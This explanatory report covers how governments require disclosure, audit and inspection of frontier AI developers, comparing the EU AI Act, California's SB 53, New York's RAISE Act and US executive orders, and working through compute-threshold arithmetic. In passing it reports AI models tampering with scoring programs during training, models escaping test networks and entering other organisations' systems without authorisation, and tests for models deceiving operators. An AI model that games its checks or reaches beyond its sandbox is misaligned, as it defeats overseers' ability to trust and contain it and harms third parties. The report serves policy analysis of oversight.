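# Government reporting and inspection of frontier AI developers

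## What frontier developers do, and the forms that oversight takes

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the largest current scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have written rules that require or invite these companies to disclose how they train their models, what their safety tests find, how they use the models internally, and what incidents occur. Some of the rules also involve outside auditors, government testers, or officials who can demand documents. Each law has its own definition of "frontier", usually based on the amount of computation used to train a model and sometimes also on the company's revenue.

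Most of these rules apply at a particular stage of a model's life cycle, so this section begins by following one model through those stages.

### One model, from plan to release

Planning for a model can start a year or more before it exists. Researchers train a series of small models to forecast how a large one would perform, and managers decide on its size, training data and chips. Outsiders can follow the physical preparations fairly well because data centres need permits and power contracts, satellites photograph them, and listed companies report their spending to shareholders. But a data centre can be used to train a new model or to serve customers of an old one, and the two uses look alike from outside. Only the company knows what it plans to train there and how capable it expects the model to be.

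The developer next pre-trains the model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program has the model predict the next fragment of a word (a token) in a text, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The computation that produces a model is called a training run, and it often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips.

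Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the program works out the correction. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 10^26 FLOP, which is also the line above which California's law applies, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years for that; 50,000 of them need about 58 days. (In designs that switch on only part of the network for each token, N counts the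 active part.) The developer knows these figures exactly. Outsiders multiply a guessed number of chips by a guessed number of days, since the leading US companies mostly no longer publish N or D for their best models.

The raw model then goes through further training, none of which is visible from outside the company. The developer shows it examples of good answers and sets it tasks that a program or another model scores. Much of the model's skill at writing code or carrying out long jobs on a computer comes from this stage. Staff may also first notice a model cheating at this stage, for example by tampering with the scoring program when it can't do the task.

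A safety test checks a model for dangerous abilities or dangerous behaviour. To test an ability, staff might put the model in a sealed computer network with hacking tools and a target, and count how often it breaks in. To test behaviour, they watch what it does without being told to, such as whether it deceives its operators when that would help it finish a task. Developers also have experts attack the model's safeguards by hand, which is called red-teaming. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers who try harder or supply better tools sometimes draw out an ability that earlier testers missed. Outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to publish at release. They don't see the abandoned tests, the hours spent on each test, or which version of the model the testers used.

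Under US law, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm, and no sector-specific rule applies, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026). Testing can itself cause incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

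Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including use before a public release or without one. Staff have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This often starts while the model is still being tested and can continue for months, during which customers and officials may not know that the model exists. California's law gives the state a limited view of internal use by requiring large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use.

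A developer can release a model through an app, sell access to it for use in other companies' software, or publish its parameters for anyone to download. It can also release a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that selected partners would get its model Mythos before wider release so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Once a model is out, independent researchers can run their own tests on it, while the developer still holds the usage records and can change the model or its filters.

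The public can therefore see the most while data centers are being built and after the finished product is released, and the least in between, when the developer learns what the model can do. Governments have several ways to get information about that period.

### Publishing, reporting, audit, inspection, licence

Suppose a model gets out of a sealed test network in March, and the company plans to release it in June. Five kinds of rules could apply, and people often confuse them.

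A duty to publish requires the company to post an account on its website. The company chooses the wording and has good reason to keep it general, because rivals and hackers can read it too. California uses this form for the frontier AI framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A duty to report requires the company to send its account to a named authority. Officials can keep the account confidential, which leaves room for more detail, but they are still reading the company's own version of events and can't compare it with the test logs without some further power.

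In an audit, an outside body other than the government checks the company's records and practices against what the company has promised or the law demands. The weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois has written safety audits into law, and California in October 2026 enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

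In an inspection, officials or people they appoint have a right to see records, systems or premises, and they choose what to examine. For example, they could ask for a developer's actual logs from March. International inspectors at nuclear sites work this way.

Under a licensing requirement, a company must wait for an authority's approval before releasing a model, whereas under publishing, reporting, audit or inspection alone it may release the model unless someone has the power to stop it and does so. In the present US federal framework, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

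Two bills pending in the House of Representatives show how fine the line between licensing and other forms of oversight can be. The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to covered models before release. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, which is close to a licence, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could go ahead if the government didn't finish its review in time. The FRONTIER Act would let developers proceed by default, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, according to the July 2026 summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

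Pre-release access, meaning government testing of a model before the developer releases it, fits none of the five forms neatly. It resembles a product inspection, except that the company can decline under Executive Order 14409. That choice may be less free in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) describes a review process that ran for weeks on informal government pressure, in a period that included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it gives no duration. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) uses the phrase "de facto" licensing, which overstates the law but may fairly describe what companies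 face. Outsiders can't settle the point without the framework, which was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October.

### The main regimes

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026. Later sections take up what each regime demands and of whom.

| Regime | Date | Authority in charge | Present status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023 | Department of Commerce | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
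| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applicable from 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office | In force; Commission enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In effect from 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services for reports; Attorney General for penalties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General for penalties | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
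| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026 | Illinois state authorities | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | NSA, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | In force; voluntary for companies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | None with power to enforce it | Voluntary; first milestones fall on 31 December 2026 |

Trump signed Order 14409 some 17 months after he revoked Order 14110. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, which is not quite right because the 2023 order required developers to report, while the 2026 order invites them to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in focus from the safety of the models towards security. The White House finalised the voluntary framework under the new order in August. It had still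 not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Accord is a short document signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it morally binding. The administration is following up on it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee's first compliance review by 31 January 2027. They face no penalty for missing either date.

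### Congress from January 2027

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI developers, and none of the American entries in the table is an act of Congress. Laws that apply to companies in general impose some relevant duties, such as requiring listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors. Executive orders are a weak substitute for a statute because they chiefly direct government agencies and a later president can cancel them with a signature, as Trump did with Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

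States have passed their own AI laws in the absence of a federal one, and the federal government has tried to preempt them, or override them with federal authority, without a statute that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these attempts and the objection of a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor an agency has the power to preempt state AI laws.

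Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The new Congress, the 120th, sits from January 2027. President Trump, a Republican, has said that AI companies should police themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there even for a bill that Trump would sign. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

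Several rival bills await that Congress. Strictly, each bill now pending lapses when the present Congress ends, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act began as a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated in June. The draft would have barred state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act itself on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

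On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, an approach lawyers call floor preemption. When Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later, the full text was not out and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Companies that want one national rule would lose most of what they hoped to gain from a federal law. If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, she also loses the Republican co-author who made the bill bipartisan, and it becomes harder to find enough votes in the Senate.

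Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which includes an NSA review, on 10 November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. Representative Ted Lieu is pushing a bill on the technical means to shut AI systems down, and Senator Mark Warner proposes a process for testing models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These proposals overlap in places but differ on whether the government should be able to hold back a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

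It is also unclear which committees would handle them. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

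## Why governments want to see how models are built and run

Several bills awaiting the new Congress would require developers to tell officials more about their models, whether or not officials could then hold a model back. The case for such reporting predates the laws now in force. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies such rules now cover.

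They complained that governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted public servants to take specific measurements, such as how accurately commercial face recognition works on people with different skin types, and repeat them to detect changes. Nearly all the sources they proposed using were public: research papers, scores on standard tests, estimates of computing cost, and products that anyone could buy. In a footnote they ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, though they said companies might share confidential warnings about security threats.

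The 2021 proposal gives only partial support to a rule that has officials read training logs. The rest of the argument depends on companies publishing less than they used to. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recalled in August 2026 that OpenAI had published details of the design, training recipe and data of its model GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its training compute, data and design. But the institute notes that outsiders today don't understand well how much a model improves with more of the later training in which a program checks its answers.

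### What companies have that the public doesn't

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Outside testers usually get less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen lists three weeks for the evaluation organisation METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

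A model can also matter without ever going on sale. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 were unreleased. OpenAI has also described pausing the internal deployment of a new model, built to work for long stretches, after it misbehaved. Outsiders know about that pause because the company chose to write about it. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a strong model private. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a model that can do the work of software engineers and researchers may be worth more to its developer as an internal tool than as a product that rivals can buy.

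The companies' figures on how much of their own research AI can do are harder to judge. The Institute for Progress cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers, with five to seven days allowed. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research and development will be fully automated by 2028. There is also disagreement about whether automation has sped anything up so far. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement with unaudited company figures.

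### Four reasons to look before release

The case for planning defences early has three premises: a dangerous ability appears in a company's internal model before attackers have it; attackers will later get something similar by buying access, stealing the model or building their own; and defenders can do something useful in the meantime, such as patching software. Whittlestone and Clark gave the example of a government that notices a burst of research on AI for cyberattacks and puts more money into cyberdefence. Acharya and Delaney state the first premise in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, where they write that internal models are the first to develop dual-use abilities in areas like hacking and bioweapon design.

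The premise about defenders is the weakest. The Institute for Progress warns that some fields may favour attackers so heavily that nobody can build or deploy a defence in time. In those fields, an early warning helps mainly if someone can delay the release. The need for officials is also open to question, since Anthropic offered Mythos to selected partners first without any statute requiring it. The best reply is that a company picks partners from the organisations it knows, and it usually can't see the intelligence on who is planning an attack.

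Governments want early warning of abilities that no model has yet. The argument is that the inputs to training indicate what a model will be able to do, that the developer knows those inputs first, and that officials could learn about them early enough to act. Whittlestone and Clark thought that data on computing, datasets and funding might give notice sooner than test scores, but they rightly claimed only that scaling laws offer a "high-level indication" of future abilities. An official who learns that a company is about to use ten times more compute should expect a better model, but still won't know whether it can help design a virus. Test results from partly trained versions would be much more informative, and only the developer has those.

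A third purpose is to check companies' safety claims. If a developer wrongly claims that a model is safe to run, people who aren't its customers may be harmed. The developer benefits when these people believe its claims, and they can't repeat its tests without the model and the records. Whittlestone and Clark worried that without active government involvement, industry would gain control of the standards and companies would assess their own work.

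This argument is now usually called "trust but verify", a name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of AI scholars wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, writes that the report's recommendations include more openness about how companies design and train models, and independent assessment of the harms the models might do. The law firm Jones Walker highlights that the report found "systemic opacity in key areas", even though many companies had published safety frameworks.

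A November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains how the approach is supposed to work under SB 53. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the claims. The trusting half is so far better developed than the verifying half, and the Carnegie writers themselves say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. (They know both sides well: one has since joined Anthropic, and another the California office that receives SB 53 reports.)

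Of the reasons for oversight, the Trump administration has most clearly taken up emergency readiness. If a model escapes or a thief copies it, officials need to know quickly what it can do, where it is running and who can shut it down, and they will learn this too slowly if they only start asking then. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a task force that Trump set up on 4 October 2026 and gave 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton wants the government informed at each step without holding developers back, and the group is considering mandatory reporting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* adds that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, will work on ways for companies to send the government "early warnings" of breaches and similar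 problems.

Those warnings cover only part of what an emergency requires. A list of contacts, running models and shutdown procedures has to exist before anything goes wrong, and a breach notice comes only afterward. The list takes little effort to collect and needn't contain much that a competitor would want.

### The evidence dilemma

The last reason is to give legislators evidence to base laws on. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't build the means to measure AI, companies' products would keep surprising them, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this problem an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature may lock in rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They present SB 53 as a partial solution, because its disclosures should produce evidence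 for later laws while the state is still deciding how strict to be.

A made-up example shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose legislators think there is a 30% chance that some practice will cause harm costing 50, and that a rule costing 10 would prevent all of it. Waiting would cost 15 on average (0.3 × 50), so they should pass the rule and pay 10. If they could find out beforehand whether the danger is real, they would pass the rule only when it is, at an average cost of 3 (0.3 × 10). The evidence is therefore worth up to 7 (10 − 3), minus the cost of collecting it. It is worth nothing if it arrives after the harm, or if they would pass the same rule whatever it showed.

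Some campaigners think legislators are already in that last position. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and co-signatories including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts had made the danger clear. They asked for binding federal safety standards and compulsory independent audits. On this view, a law that only gathers information uses up time the public may not have. The Carnegie writers agree that more should follow SB 53, so the two groups disagree about how much to require now.

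SB 53 produces evidence on some subjects but hardly any on others. The Institute for Progress points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research, the subject legislators know least about.

### Proposals to disclose how AI builds AI

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), details such a scheme. It borrows from US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce major events in between. A developer would report every quarter on the automation of its research, and again within four business days of discovering a material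 change. The requirement would apply to companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The filings would be based on quantities that an examiner can check against the logs, such as the share of compute that goes to AI working on its own (say, 30%) and the share of its output that a person reviews (say, 2%). A claim that AI did the work of 500 researchers is much harder to test, because it depends on a guess about how long people would have taken, so the blueprint treats such estimates as a supplement. Developers would also report whether reviewers can step in before others build on the AI's work, and whether that work arrives slowly enough for reviewers to assess it.

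Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for singling out the use of AI to automate AI research. First, automated research could speed up every other danger from AI so much that standards can't keep pace. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting is easier to set up now. Third, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate out of control or stall, and the evidence is accumulating inside companies that have reason to keep it private. The third reason seems the strongest because it holds even if the fears about automated research turn out to be wrong.

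The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish many of the same numbers voluntarily, and opposes a legal mandate to disclose them. It would require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents. Publication has the advantage of letting outside researchers test the figures, whereas most filings under the blueprint would be confidential. But developers' openness in 2020 was also voluntary, and it didn't last.

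The pending Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, is milder. It would let federal evaluators request companies' internal metrics, including estimates of work that no human reviewed, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. MeriTalk reported that Harrigan's office said participation in the evaluations would stay voluntary, so a company could presumably avoid these requests by not participating.

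### Where voluntary disclosure runs out

Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and results. A card normally appears at release, too late to give early warning or much time to prepare defences. It also contains the developer's own safety claims, so anyone checking those claims needs other evidence.

Voluntary access can go much further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information on how staff used and monitored them. This is the best evidence that governments don't need to compel access. However, xAI did not take part, METR is not a government, and any of the four companies can decline next time.

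Requiring companies to share information matters most when that information could hurt them, so the case for compulsion is strongest in emergencies and for checking safety claims. It is weaker for defence planning, since a developer that wants to release a model has its own reasons to help others patch their systems first. Legislators need figures that every company counts in the same way, which scattered voluntary publication is unlikely to provide. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies trade transparency about internal systems for access to energy and help with security. That might persuade a company that is short of energy, but it gives the government little leverage over a company that needs neither energy nor security help.

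The records a government needs also depend on why it wants them. Early warning depends most on records of planned compute, training methods and interim test results. Defence planners don't need to know how a model was trained if they know what the current internal model can do. Someone checking a claim mostly needs the finished model and the test logs, but sometimes needs training records too, because a good score means little if the developer trained the model on the test. In an emergency, officials need to know how the model is running. OpenAI's account of its paused model supports looking at use as well as tests, because the company built new evaluations from failures it had observed in deployment.

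### An agency that can read the reports

Reporting requirements assume that someone competent reads what developers submit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, had no formal authorisation from Congress as of June 2026. That month, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described a draft bill that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million and has proposed a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside the companies.

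Funding won't settle what governments should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal law for not stating the prerequisites for its severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and audits. If companies define "autonomous work" differently, officials won't be able to compare the numbers in the companies' quarterly filings.

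Whittlestone and Clark answered the complaint that governments lack expert staff by arguing that governments acquire expertise by doing the measuring. That is plausible for a pilot project, but less reassuring when the first filing that needs an expert reader might describe a model that is already running.

Collecting information about models does not by itself give a government the power to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting senior officials halt dangerous development or use, with an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Without such a power, an agency could warn hospitals and banks or tell Congress what it had found, but it could not make a developer stop. People who knew the reports existed might wrongly assume that someone had the power to do so.

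## Which developers and models are covered

A legislature that wants reports from frontier developers must define the term in a way that a company can apply before it knows how its next model will perform. Laws and bills so far use four kinds of trigger: the compute used to train a model, the company's revenue or spending, the model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and an official's decision. Several combine two or more of these.

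### Four kinds of trigger

One advantage of training compute is that developers know it early. According to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, companies reserve chips long before a run, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks. They called it the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, which supports using it as a first filter, not as a measure of danger.

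California's threshold is 10^26 operations, while the EU has two thresholds. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and limit that risk, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) explains. The revoked US order of 2023 used 10^26 for most models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) records. The lower threshold presumably reflects a worry that a specialised model could help design a pathogen despite being much smaller than a chatbot.

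Size thresholds exempt small firms from the heavier duties. Every frontier developer in California must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. According to the National Law Review, only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish a frontier AI framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois use largely similar definitions, judging by the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares their laws with the federal draft of June 2026.

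A model's tested ability is the criterion closest to what legislators worry about. But somebody has to build a good test, and the developer may not learn the result until it has built the model. This criterion can also discourage testing, because a company has a reason not to look for a dangerous result if finding one would bring it under the law.

Designation lets an official cover a model that falls outside the fixed thresholds. Under the EU Act, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*. The criteria include the model's size, data and compute. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will, and can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article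 52* lets a provider ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence.

| Rule | Model test | Company test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations (presumed), tested ability, or Commission decision | None |
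| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | Same | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (pending), frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
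| FRONTIER Act, very large | Same | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified test of cyber ability | None |

### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

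The estimate C = 6 × N × D is enough to sort most models. Take one with 400 billion parameters (N) and 15 trillion training tokens (D):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is above the EU's 10^25 and below California's 10^26. The developer would have to notify Brussels and would owe California nothing under SB 53 on account of this model. Now take one with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

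6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is above both thresholds. On 50,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, the training run would pass the EU's threshold within a week and California's more than seven weeks after that.

In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model activates only 50 billion parameters per token, its training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is a twentieth of the earlier figure and below both thresholds. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count could therefore misjudge whether the law covers the model.

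The thresholds also correspond to very different costs. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, 10^25 about $14 million, and 10^23 about $139,000. A university laboratory could afford 10^23 operations but nowhere near 10^26.

### Where training compute misleads

The formula covers pre-training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that people once assumed about 99% of training compute went to pre-training. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training, including reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that a program scores), used 10 to 20% of the total, and they expected that share to grow.

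Whether a law counts training done after pre-training can decide whether it covers a model. If a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications along with the original run, so it would cover this model. The total is still an imperfect proxy for capability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more to a model's skill at, say, hacking than one spent on pre-training.

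It is also unclear whether the total should include work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the compute another model used to write the training text. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would include repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise keep large parts of their process out of the total. That seems right, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer these questions differently, and the same model will be covered in one state but not in another.

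Heavy computation at the time of use is harder to address by changing a definition. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that do better on many tasks when they get more time to work on an answer. OpenAI released a small version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research that put it at 100 billion parameters, but caution that the figure may be wrong. At that size, it would have needed roughly 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, several times the amounts in the examples above. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one job, and there seems to be little reason to consider the group safe just because each model took little compute to train.

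None of the compute-based regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. The paper cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who list ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a training-compute threshold. These include using more compute when the model runs, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an existing model. *Beyond Training* still supports using compute as an initial screen, and objects only to using it to govern what happens after training.

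Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", creates another gap. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even if its teacher was the trillion-parameter model above. Like the European Commission, *Practical Principles* would add the teacher's compute to the student's. But the paper would exclude openly available resources, so a company that distilled from a model anyone can download would presumably still not be covered. A law that counted every teacher's compute would cover a great many small students, most of them harmless.

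Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A modifier who can't know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts this figure at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. The one-third test exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's safeguards, which can take far less compute than that.

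The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for modifications to that of the "preceding foundation model", but its definitions don't make clear whether a company that lightly retunes someone else's frontier model has "trained" one. If it has, a small firm could become a frontier developer after a few hours of retuning.

Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest training run grows 64-fold in three years, and a fixed compute threshold that once covered only the leading developers also covers companies far behind them. Cheaper chips have the same effect, as critics of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, complained in 2024. The bill's sponsors responded by adding a second condition, that the compute must also cost over $100 million. The governor later vetoed the bill.

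Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold can end up too high for the danger it was meant to catch. The FRONTIER Act tells an under secretary of commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years and to take "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but the official may only raise them. If algorithms improve so much that 10^25 operations can produce a model as dangerous as 10^26 can now, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls for a power to lower it without one. The drafters may have feared that an agency would use such a power to cover small firms, but the company-size tiers already limit those firms' obligations.

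Researchers disagree about whether these flaws rule out compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support the thresholds if officials manage them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside measures that track risk more closely.

### Covering the company instead

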